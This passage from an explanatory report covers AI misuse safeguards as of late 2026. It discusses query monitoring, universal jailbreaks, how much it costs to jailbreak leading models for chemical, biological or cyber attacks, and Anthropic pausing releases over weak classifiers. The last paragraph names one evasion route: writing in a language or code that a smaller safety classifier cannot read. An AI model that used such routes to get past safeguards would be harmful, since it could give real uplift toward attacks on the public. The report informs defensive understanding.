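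Monitoring across queries could also detect some criminals who split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. But someone who copies a finished universal jailbreak may never trigger a flag, so monitoring protects best while an attack is still being developed. Once the jailbreak is finished, the model's developer has to find out about it quickly, through a bounty or a leak, and retrain the classifier. None of this works for a model with downloadable weights, because whoever runs it can leave the classifier out.

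### Where things stood in late 2026

Companies differ widely in how much of this protection they use. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks.

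However, Ma and colleagues' coding agents jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on every request in their own test. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI also reported that the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. The institute had much more information about the safeguards than an ordinary user would, so its results and FAR.AI's can both be right.

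On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require," as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

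The passage that Johnson quotes doesn't identify the weakness. The models may be improving faster than their classifiers. A classifier has to use little compute, so it is usually smaller than the model it guards, and UK AISI warns that an attacker could therefore use a language or code that the main model understands but the classifier can't read. Even if the classifier is as reliable as before, each answer it misses could do more harm when it comes from a more capable model.
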